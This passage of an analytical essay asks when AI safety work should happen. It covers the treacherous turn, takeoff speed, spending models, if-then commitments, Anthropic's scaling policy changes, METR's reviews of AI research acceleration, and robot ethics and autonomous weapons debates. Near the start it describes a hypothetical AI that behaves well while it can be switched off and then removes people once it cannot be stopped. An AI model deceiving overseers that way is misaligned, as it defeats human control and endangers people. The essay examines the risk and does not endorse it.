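One reason to start early is that what people learn from weaker AI systems may mislead them about stronger ones. Rats and humans are both vulnerable to heroin, but evolution never produced a defence because for hundreds of millions of years no animal was clever enough to make the drug. Similarly, a flaw in an AI might stay hidden until the AI can exploit it. Suppose a system's goal is to cure cancer regardless of the harm. As long as people can easily switch it off, its best plan is to research new medicines, which they will support. Once they can't stop it, removing them may become the more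 effective plan. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. The system would behave well in every test that people could safely run, so trial and error would make them confident before the danger appeared.

This is a serious objection to the claim that later work is better aimed, but it also creates a problem for early work. If experiments on weak systems can't reveal how a powerful one will behave, they can't confirm a theory about it either. Alexander wanted theorists to predict such turns and design systems that avoid them, but without experiments it is hard to see how anyone would know that a design had worked.

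Alexander's other main reason is the possibility of a fast takeoff, or foom. He argued that a human-level AI would not stay at human level for long. With a calculator, an encyclopedia, more storage and a hundred times the processing speed, it would know almost everything and do a day's thinking in fifteen minutes. If it then studied computer science and improved its own design, people might face a much stronger system before they had time to test human-level ones.

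Alexander also drew on the evolution of human intelligence, a case Hanson found awkward. Suppose having two hundred eyes let a species dominate the world, while any smaller number was no better than two. The hard part would be evolving an eye, but species with eyes might go for ages without reaching two hundred. Intelligence could be similar. Humans separated from chimpanzees only a few million years ago, which seems too short a time to redesign a brain but long enough to enlarge one. If so, building an AI as clever as a rat might require most of the discoveries needed to build one cleverer than a person. This is an argument from one case, and it leaves open how much computing power the enlargement would take.

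He also gave a simpler reason, which doesn't depend on an AI turning treacherous or on a sudden leap in capability. The experts' median date for human-level AI was 2040, which left 25 years. Philosophers had been discussing Pascal's wager, a famous argument for belief in God that relies on an enormous payoff, for 345 years without finding a general answer to that kind of reasoning. Some problems take longer than people expect, as the scientists who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 discovered after allowing two months to teach computers human language. This simplest form of the lead-time argument shows that delay is risky if engineers will need an answer to the puzzle Pascal's wager poses. But they may find a way around it, and three centuries of failure are also some evidence that another 25 years would not be enough.

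Alexander asked for little. He thought money might no longer be the main obstacle after a recent $10 million donation from Elon Musk, and that the field mostly needed clever people from philosophy, mathematics, neuroscience and AI. Hanson, who thought a hundred researchers would probably be enough, could have accepted a programme of that size without changing his view about when most of the work should happen.

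### How fast to spend the money

Funders face the same choice in a more measurable form. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model to find the best rate of spending. They imagined a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk and divides each year's spending between research and influence over AI developers. The funder wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well:

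chance of success = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

In this formula, *p(t)* is the probability density of AGI arriving at time *t*, and *Q(t)* is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then. The discount rate *d*, which they put at 2 per cent a year, allows for other disasters that would make the work useless. *Q* rises along an S-shaped curve as the funder's stock of research and influence grows, so early efforts add little, middle ones add a lot and later ones add little again.

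They assumed a starting capital of $4 billion, growing at 20 per cent a year at first and slowing towards 8.5 per cent. They also assumed that doubling a year's research budget produces only 1.23 times as much new research, which counts against leaving all the spending to the last minute. In their model, influence loses half its value in under three years and becomes more expensive as competitors arrive. The best average rates of spending for 2022 to 2030, as a share of capital per year, were roughly as follows.

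| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Funders were actually spending at most 3 per cent. Compared with a steady 4 per cent a year, the best schedule improved the chance of success by about 39 per cent in the medium case with a median date of 2030, but by less than 2 per cent in the hard case with a median date of 2050. When the problem is hard and the date is distant, nothing the funder can afford makes much difference yet. Those conditions are close to the ones Hanson believes in, and under them, following his advice to save would reduce the chance of success very little.

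The exact percentages are uncertain. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook chose their values after thinking about each for at least five minutes, and sometimes no longer. When he allowed for uncertainty in nearly all of them, the best fixed rate fell to between 4 and 6 per cent. The model also leaves out research that other people would do anyway. Cook and Corlouer considered this omission the model's biggest weakness, because the funder's timing hardly matters if outsiders do most of the work.

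The model's capital estimate was $32.3 billion held by donors sympathetic to the cause, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks after the model appeared. In the model, a poorer funder should generally spend a smaller share of its money, so correcting the estimate lowers the recommended spending rates. The collapse also shows that savings can disappear before anyone uses them, a risk of waiting that a smooth rate of return hides.

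Other money arrived. By Cook and Corlouer's count, Open Philanthropy had given $243.5 million to AI risk since its first grant in 2015. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, gave $409 million in 2025 alone and is allocating $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026. This partly supports Hanson, because resources did increase as the danger came to seem closer. It also weakens Cotton-Barratt's direct model, because the increase came well before 2035 and the soon problem will have more resources than seemed likely in 2015. If the later problem gets only twice as much work instead of ten times as much, his 3.3 falls to 0.66. But more money doesn't show that there were enough trained people to hire, and a shortage of them was Wei Dai's objection to saving.

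### Whether early arrival is where effort counts most

By 2026 people in AI safety often argued that they should focus on the earliest plausible dates for advanced AI, because an early arrival would be the most neglected case and the most dangerous. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor challenged this in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note. They asked how much good a person could do if companies fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, setting aside how likely each date was.

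The impact of people trying to prevent AI from seizing power is the amount by which they reduce the risk multiplied by the value of the future they save. If advanced AI arrives later, they have longer to gather resources and understand the problem, although others will also be doing more. MacAskill and Taylor thought most people had overlooked the value of the future, so each of them estimated the chance that a world without an AI takeover would go nearly as well as possible. Taylor's estimates were 0.21 if advanced AI arrives in 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. MacAskill's were far lower, at 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043, but were also highest for 2035. Very rapid progress in 2027 would make it easier for a handful of people to seize control. By 2045 China would be more likely to lead, and both thought this would also make extreme concentration of power more likely.

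On these figures, success in 2035 is worth 1.29 times as much as success in 2027 according to Taylor, and 1.54 times as much according to MacAskill. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Taylor and MacAskill thought experienced researchers and policymakers who could start immediately might well achieve the larger cut, but funders probably could not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a couple of years. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should think mostly about dates more than ten years off, when humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover.

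MacAskill and Taylor acknowledged that their estimates were rough and that 2027 might easily have come first if they had made them on another day. Their conclusion also supports deferral less than it may seem to, because both 2027 and 2035 fall within the period that Cotton-Barratt called "soon", and because they warn that some work for later dates has to begin now, such as building up AI safety research in China.

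The newsletter Multiplier reached a different result in 2026 by giving more weight to neglect. It started from a forecast that 15 per cent of the important decisions about AI would come before 2029 and 40 per cent after 2036. It counted work as three times as effective if the decisions come before 2029, and a third as effective if they come after 2036, as it would be if they come in between. This weighting raises the share before 2029 to 44 per cent and lowers the share after 2036 to 13. The multipliers came from an internal survey on a slightly different question, and the post says they may be completely wrong. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that switching from short-term plans to long-term ones is easier than the reverse, although projects such as building a community cannot be rushed at the end.

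Ord's 2026 essay supports preparing for both early and late dates. His range for the arrival of transformative AI was 3 to 100 years, with a one-in-five chance of it arriving within five. He argued that this uncertainty will probably last until the events are happening, when only crude responses will be possible, so waiting for it to clear means settling for those responses. He wanted governments to do more about an early arrival, but suspected that specialists were neglecting slower projects. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much effect, so a one-in-five chance of being too late still leaves it with 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have had. Ord noted that direct safety work also has an advantage now, because fewer people are doing it than will be later, and that in some cases this outweighs the risk of a slow project finishing too late.

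## The case for acting at thresholds set in advance, and how thresholds have worked

People who want to wait and people who want to start early disagree largely about when AI will have abilities that require precautions, and nobody can settle that yet. Supporters of a middle position say that burdensome precautions can wait, provided that people decide beforehand which ability would make a precaution necessary, how to test for that ability, and what to do when a model has it. Someone who expects the ability next year can accept this commitment, and so can someone who expects it in fifty years, since it would require little beyond some testing for a long time.

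Supporters call these promises if-then commitments. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains to newcomers how they work. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Transformer also credits Paul Christiano and the British government, among others. Karnofsky discloses in the paper that he is married to the president of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

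### From threshold to safeguard

Karnofsky works through the example of chemical and biological weapons in detail. Only a small share of people know how to make one, and very few of those people want to. A model that could do the work of an expert adviser would weaken that protection, because it would give the expertise to any determined person with access to it.

The threshold in his example is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep knowledge of the subject. A "substantial" chance might be anything above 10 per cent.

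Once a model reaches the threshold, its developer may release it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and must store it where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal its weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet both conditions must not release the model or even keep it. In practice, Karnofsky says, it would probably have to pause development when it saw the threshold approaching.

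Testing whether a model has reached the threshold is harder than stating the threshold. Ideally, researchers would give some novices the model and basic equipment, give others only the equipment, and see how many in each group managed to build a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers use substitutes. They can set laboratory tasks that use a harmless microbe, though this is slow and expensive. They can have a human expert play a future AI in an online chat, find out where novices most need help, and turn the conversations into quick automated tests. The cheapest method, and the most common in 2024, is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

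Such questions are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is probably safe, but one that does well might still be unable to guide a novice through months of laboratory work. The results can also understate a model's ability, if better prompts or extra tools would have raised its score, or overstate it, if the model may have memorised the answers. Karnofsky's remedy is a buffer: safeguards become due when the tests suggest that the ability is near, before anyone is sure that the model has it.

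Setting a threshold in advance helps by giving engineers a deadline. A company that expects to reach the threshold in two years can already work out how many security staff to hire. This answers part of the case for starting early, because the company can design an expensive safeguard now and delay only putting it in place.

Karnofsky thought that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large profits, and that regulators would eventually have to enforce the promises. The scheme suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. He suggested that early promises could include an escape clause, releasing a company if a rival that had made no such promise came close to building a more capable model. He also warned against assuming the method would be good enough if extremely dangerous abilities arrived within a few years.

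### The safeguards of 2025

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed with similar frameworks. OpenAI rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. It promised to release a model only if safeguards brought the rating down to medium or below, and to stop developing any model whose rating it could not bring down to high. Google DeepMind defined its thresholds but left safeguards to be chosen case by case, so outsiders could not tell in advance which safeguards a threshold would require. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. ASL-3 was close to Karnofsky's example, with protection against users seeking weapons advice and against the theft of weights. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, says that Anthropic originally committed to pause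 development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

By May 2025 Anthropic had also decided what to do when its tests were inconclusive. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed it to release or store a model if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the matching safeguards were in place. A model that might have passed a threshold was not sufficiently far away from it, so it needed the safeguards.

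Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards that month without having confirmed that any model had crossed the threshold. The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen users' requests and the answers they receive. OpenAI did much the same in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user. In the accompanying safety document, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but would apply its safeguards for highly capable models as a precaution.

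These are the best examples of the method working. Anthropic published its plans for the ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, while it was still building them, and had them in use seven months later. Waiting for proof of danger would have meant releasing those models without the safeguards, while insisting on them in 2023 would have meant paying to protect models that could not yet give useful weapons advice. Anthropic (2026) concluded in a review of its policy that the promise had led it to develop stronger classifiers, at a reasonable cost to the business. This is the company's assessment of itself, but it is plausible because the policy made the safeguards a condition of launching a product.

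### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published the same review on 24 February 2026 to explain why it was giving up the most demanding part of the policy, the promise to pause on its own whenever its safeguards fell short.

One reason was that the thresholds had proved much vaguer in practice than Anthropic had expected. Its models were passing most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high, for the reason Karnofsky gives. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were already available by the time such studies finished. The company called this the "zone of ambiguity". It could respond to the uncertainty by adding safeguards to its own models, but it could not use ambiguous results to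 persuade other companies or governments to act.

Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in as the dangers became clearer, but found that they had moved slowly. It also doubted that it could meet the higher safety levels alone. The research organisation RAND had described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND judged that nobody could yet meet this standard and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

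Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds the argument that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor reports that a company executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

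The policy still has thresholds. For each one, Anthropic now lists what it plans to do whatever happens, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it is clearly ahead of everyone else with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will also wait if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and it can't yet match them.

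The new policy goes further than the escape clause Karnofsky suggested. His clause would release a company from its promise once a less careful rival got close. Under the new policy, Anthropic's promise applies only if it has clear evidence about its rivals, which it concedes it will often lack. Anthropic has not promised to stop when several companies are a few months apart and at least one has weak safeguards.

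The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the critics, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. In a follow-up post, he added that many people had relied on the old promises in important decisions, and that the new policy was designed above all for flexibility.

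Anthropic's reasons deserve to be taken seriously, particularly the point about security that no company can provide alone. But when it wrote its first policy, the company already expected that some later safeguards would be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and it hoped that governments would be ready by then. People commit to a response in advance so that they will follow through when doing so becomes hard. Anthropic withdrew its promise before that point, and it acknowledged that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals raced ahead. Withdrawing a promise openly beforehand is better than breaking it quietly later, but the withdrawal still gives opponents of thresholds a very clear example of a voluntary one giving way under competition.

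### Moving the line

Anthropic had been changing its thresholds and the rules around them since 2024. In October of that year it changed the threshold for models that can copy themselves and keep running without human help, so that reaching it would only prompt more testing and not automatically require stricter safeguards. The company had decided that the ability was less dangerous at that level than it had thought. It also doubled the time allowed between full rounds of tests from three months to six, because it had found that the shorter interval led to rushed work. On 14 May 2025, the month it switched on ASL-3, it amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

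Other changes made the policy stricter. The October 2024 version introduced a threshold for models that can greatly speed up AI research, and in March 2025 Anthropic added one for models that could help state weapons programmes with moderate resources. Many of the revisions look like honest learning. A threshold written in 2023 was a guess about models that nobody had built, and it was limited by the same lack of foresight that makes deferrers distrust early work. Refusing to correct it would have meant enforcing a mistake. But the company that corrects the threshold also has a product it wants to release, so an outsider can't easily tell whether it made a change because it had learned something or because the change was convenient.

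Anthropic's February 2026 policy set the threshold for AI research at the point where a model could bring about in one year as much AI progress as had taken two years between 2018 and 2024. Readers pointed out that this was unclear, and in April Anthropic explained that it meant a doubling in the pace at which AI abilities improve, not in the productivity of its researchers. The company said the clarification did not significantly change the policy.

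Figures published later that year show how far apart the two readings are. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, started from the fact that models improve partly through more computing power and partly through better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, the methods must improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Suppose that the two matter equally and combine in the simplest way economists use:

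rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, labour must then increase by a factor of two to three squared, or roughly four to nine. AI could therefore quadruple researchers' productivity before Anthropic's threshold applied. Cotra's model is very simple, and she stresses the uncertainty, but it suggests that the threshold would have been reached much earlier under the reading Anthropic rejected.

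### When the tests fall behind

The threshold for AI research also shows how testing can lag. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the version of the threshold then in force. It admitted that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence, and that its assessments were more subjective than it wanted. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model without waiting for a firmer answer, another case of treating doubt as a reason to act.

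METR (2026) examined the research section of the risk report that Anthropic published later that month. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR thought provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people tend to answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More seriously, it had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests and the fact that nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field of research.

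*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's next risk report, notes that by the summer Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had saturated, meaning that models scored too highly for the tests to tell them apart. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence.

Anthropic said in the public version of that report that AI was speeding up its progress significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version it gave METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed a factor of two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration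 of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no scientific significance, but it matters when the threshold is 2, because a company at 1.97 can report that it has not crossed it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

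METR published a broader investigation on the same day, 5 November. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small team spent eleven weeks examining internal test results, computing power, staffing and staff surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

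The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Tasks with clear answers may also be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic removed the majority of what the team had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains, so outsiders can't check most of the evidence. The company said the material could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but the removal leaves the public relying on METR's word about whether the threshold had been crossed.

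The investigation still provided a check that thresholds need, since outsiders with access to private data corrected a company's account of its own position. But Anthropic's August report covered its models only up to 15 July, and METR's review came almost four months after that date. If progress was twice as fast as before, Anthropic's models improved in that time as much as they previously would have in seven or eight months. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update on publicly available models, that the relevant abilities were getting harder to measure.

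Different companies' thresholds are also hard to compare. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Google's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model lists both of the company's thresholds for automated AI research as not reached. Google's models may have been less useful to its researchers than Anthropic's were, or its thresholds may be higher. Nobody outside the companies can tell which, because there is no common test.

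### When the safeguard is not ready

Under the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026, the research threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause. In early November, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it told investors in a securities filing that it might imminently meet this threshold. In an amended filing dated 10 November, it said it had done so. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

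Cotra had argued four days earlier that the threshold had already been crossed. If Anthropic was right, it acted on a forecast, as Karnofsky's buffer is meant to make companies do. But if Cotra was right, Anthropic's announcement came late, and calling it a forecast made a missed threshold look like foresight. METR's estimates range widely enough to fit either account.

Crossing the threshold did not lead to fully adequate protection. In the February policy, Anthropic's own plans for this level included ambitious security research, keeping records of all critical development work and using AI to search those records for threats. Its recommendation for the industry was far more demanding. A developer should argue convincingly that using its model or stealing the weights would not make anyone, including a team backed by a leading state, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic said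 it could not promise to meet that standard alone.

Safeguards can also fail after a company installs them. The August risk report disclosed a gap in Anthropic's classifiers that the company had not noticed for eleven months, which led it to reconsider its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The 2025 safeguards were meant to address this risk, and Anthropic had seemed well prepared for it.

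On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training its next model, by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Amodei said that the delay was mainly to gain time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, and that no incident had prompted it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that he was willing to postpone training further if necessary. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve the abilities of later ones.

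This resembles an if-then commitment, since the company judged that its safeguards were not ready for the next model and stopped until they were better. But it chose the standard shortly before applying it, and no earlier promise obliged it to stop. Supporters of thresholds can point out that the company waited despite heavy competition, though sceptics can reply that the decision depended on its leaders' judgement that autumn, which promises made in advance are supposed to replace.

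The six-week delay seems unlikely to slow AI much. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but he was describing the harm to Anthropic's competitive position, which can be large even when dangerous AI is barely delayed.

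The estimate is less damaging if the aim was to prepare. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects that included alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Even six weeks of their work would equal more than eleven years of one person's. Some safeguards, such as better classifiers or tighter control over who can reach the weights, might improve noticeably with that much effort. Security that can withstand the most capable states probably would not, because by Anthropic's own account it requires help from governments, and it is too late for a company to start on it only when it reaches the threshold.

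## Robot ethics in the 2000s and the charge of distraction

The argument over which AI problems could wait is much older than the capability thresholds that companies began writing in 2023. A well-documented round began in December 2006, when the British government released a short paper on whether robots might one day claim rights.

The paper, *Utopian Dream or Rise of the Machines?*, was one of 246 that the government had commissioned on possible developments over the next fifty years. It was a little over 700 words long, according to the roboticist Alan Winfield (2007) in a blog post, *The Rights of Robot*. The paper suggested that if people achieved artificial intelligence, there might be calls to give robots human rights. It placed the issue 21 to 50 or more years away and gave it one star out of three for likelihood. It also described robots voting and paying taxes, and said that states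 would then owe them "income support, housing and possibly robo-healthcare", as quoted by Davoudi (2006) in *UK report says robots will have rights*. Robot rights could increase output and prosperity if governments managed the change well, the paper added, though perhaps at the expense of the environment.

Newspapers mostly left out the "if" in the prediction. The Financial Times headlined Davoudi's article with the claim that robots *will* have rights, and Network Computing's *Robots Will Get Same Rights As Humans* (2006) put this about fifty years away. A USA Today story, reposted by Slice of SciFi (2006), stated that the paper did not address how likely any of this was, although Winfield found a likelihood rating on it. Many people who laughed at the prediction were probably laughing at an unconditional version that the consultants had not made.

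### What the roboticists wanted to discuss instead

Winfield had read the paper itself, and thought parts of it could have come from the cartoon *Futurama*. He judged the chance of robots having human rights within 20 to 50 years "so small as to be negligible", because robots in 2007 were about as intelligent as insects and the technical gap between them and human intelligence was enormous. He could imagine rights for sentient robots that had hopes and could discuss art, philosophy and mathematics. Even for such robots he expected slow progress, since many humans still lacked the rights of man two centuries after people first set them out.

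In April 2007 he and two colleagues spoke to the press before a public debate at London's Science Museum. BBC News' *Robot future poses hard questions* (2007) quotes Winfield calling concerns about robot rights "just a distraction". Owen Holland of the University of Essex called the paper "poorly informed, poorly supported by science" and sensationalist. He wanted an informed debate "about the right issues".

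The roboticists had several concerns that they wanted debated at once. Samsung had built a robotic sentry with two cameras and a machine gun for the border between North and South Korea. Winfield asked who would be at fault if an autonomous robot killed someone. Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield imagined a miners' strike at which the authorities sent in robots with water cannon. He also feared that it would become cheaper to leave old people in large hospitals where machines looked after them. The group had similar worries about surveillance.

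These were also predictions. Winfield told the BBC that fault was not yet an issue, because responsibility still lay with a robot's designer or operator, but would become one as robots grew more autonomous. He was putting off the question of robot rights while urging people to work sooner on fault, which is consistent if fault was much closer to becoming a problem. A sentry gun that fires without a human order required far less new technology than a robot that deserves a vote. Hanson's later rule, that work should begin when the lead time roughly matches the time left, also puts fault first.

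The paper's earliest date is 2027, so its forecast cannot yet be tested, and Winfield may well be right about the fifty years. His reason now looks weaker, because language models can already discuss art, philosophy and mathematics, which he had described as abilities of a very distant machine. They did so in under twenty years, without first becoming clever robots. Whether any of them is sentient is a separate question, on which the later debate about AI welfare depends.

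### A roadmap, a charter and five principles

Other people were trying to settle what robot ethics should cover. The Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio organised a first symposium on "roboethics" in Sanremo in 2004. Two years later he coordinated a Roboethics Roadmap for EURON, a European network of robotics researchers. The roadmap asked researchers to identify the ethical problems that robots could cause within about ten years, in fields such as medicine, the home and war. It was addressed to the people who design, make and use robots. The contributors set aside consciousness, free will and dignity in machines as premature. One of the field's first documents therefore contained a deferral, and it gave a time horizon, which deferrals seldom do. The roadmap had no legal force, and it led mainly to more research and a community of people to do it.

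South Korea's government, by contrast, announced in March 2007 that it would have a charter of robot ethics ready within the year, and put a science-fiction writer on the drafting team. The charter was meant to stop robots from harming people and people from abusing robots. Officials were in a hurry because they hoped to see a robot in every home by 2020 at the latest. A draft appeared, and a 2008 law to promote the robot industry provided for a charter, but the government seems never to have brought a final version into force. The household robots that spread were mainly vacuum cleaners, and the delay in making rules against abusing them appears to have harmed nobody.

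Sharkey argued for haste in *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics*, published in *Science* in December 2008. Sales of service robots had reached an estimated 5.5 million and might double in two years. He asked for international guidelines on two uses before they became widespread. One was the care of children and old people, because nobody knew how long hours with a robot minder would affect a small child. The other was autonomous weapons, because no robot could reliably tell a soldier from a civilian. His request about care led to no international guidelines, and robot nannies did not become common. There was more action on weapons. Sharkey helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, a coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, and governments began holding informal expert meetings on the subject in 2014.

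In September 2010 two British research councils, one for engineering and one for the humanities, brought together a group of experts that included Winfield. The group wrote five principles, which the councils published in 2011:

1. Nobody should design robots solely or primarily to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and should design and operate robots to comply with the law, including the law on privacy.
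3. Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts, and designers should not use an illusion of feelings or intentions to exploit vulnerable users.
5. It should always be possible to find out who is legally responsible for a robot.

The voluntary principles contributed to a 2016 British standard on the ethical design of robots, a modest but real result. They also answered Winfield's 2007 question by stating that a person must always be responsible. They treated robots as tools, which is closer to denying the question of robot rights than to postponing it. The exception for national security left the hardest part of the weapons problem for others to solve.

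The fourth and fifth principles have kept much of their value, although they were written for physical robots and the machines that now talk to vulnerable people are mostly chatbots. They concern what designers owe to users, which depends very little on how the machine works. The nearsightedness Ord describes is a much smaller problem for such work than for research on a particular design.

### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

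Of the questions treated as urgent, autonomous weapons have the longest record. Since 2014 governments have discussed them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts or bans weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) gives the UN's definition of them as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The convention makes decisions by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block one.

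Russia has argued for waiting to regulate autonomous weapons since at least 2017, when it described the "lack of working samples of such weapons systems" as the main problem in the discussion (Defense One, 2017). In a working paper, the Russian Federation (2018) complained that the talks were speculative because no such weapons were operating and states had no common understanding of what they were. These objections match two premises of the deferral argument, that the technology is far off and that early action would be poorly aimed. In *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), the Russian Federation called it "premature" to discuss negotiating rules of conduct. But it relied more on the claims that existing humanitarian law was sufficient and that autonomous weapons could reduce mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical state. In a 2024 submission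 to the UN, it again called such discussions premature and said it saw no convincing reason for immediate restrictions.

The United States gave a more careful version of the deferral argument. In March 2023 the State Department (2023) told the website Breaking Defense that it was "not the right time" to start negotiating a binding treaty. It expected negotiations to fail because states still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what problem they were trying to solve. It proposed that states first spell out what humanitarian law already requires of these weapons, which it said any responsible treaty would need anyway. A year later, though, a US submission started from the position that humanitarian law already provided the framework. Le Poidevin (2026) reports in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that Washington's position had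 hardened by September 2026. It wanted something closer to guidelines than to a treaty, and Russia, India and Turkey agreed.

Human Rights Watch (2016) had answered the demand for agreed definitions ten years earlier, in a statement that listed "it is premature" among the fallacies in the debate. Its representative, who had taken part in seven weapons negotiations, said that states almost always agreed on definitions last, because definitions determine what a treaty covers. Nobody wants to sign a treaty without knowing what it covers, but if the representative is right, a state that insists on a definition before negotiating is asking for the result of the negotiation in advance.

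Russia's own definition makes the difficulty worse. In 2024 it proposed to count only fully autonomous systems that carry out missions "without any involvement of the operator", and it wanted existing highly automated weapons kept out of any special category. A weapon with any operator involvement would not qualify, so the talks could still be about future weapons however much of the work machines were already doing. The Russian Federation (2026) later extended the demand for definitions to military AI in general, saying that states should agree on basic terms, including "AI" itself, before they discuss prohibitions.

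If Russia's main objection had been the lack of working weapons, it should have weakened as they appeared. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that armed forces have used semi-autonomous weapons with AI assistance in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. Russia can reply that these are not the fully autonomous systems it meant. But its belief that existing law is enough does not depend on a date or a capability, and it has proposed no way for other states to know when the time to act has come. Its position looks much more like permanent opposition than deferral. The American position was closer to deferral in 2023, but it has since moved toward permanent opposition too.

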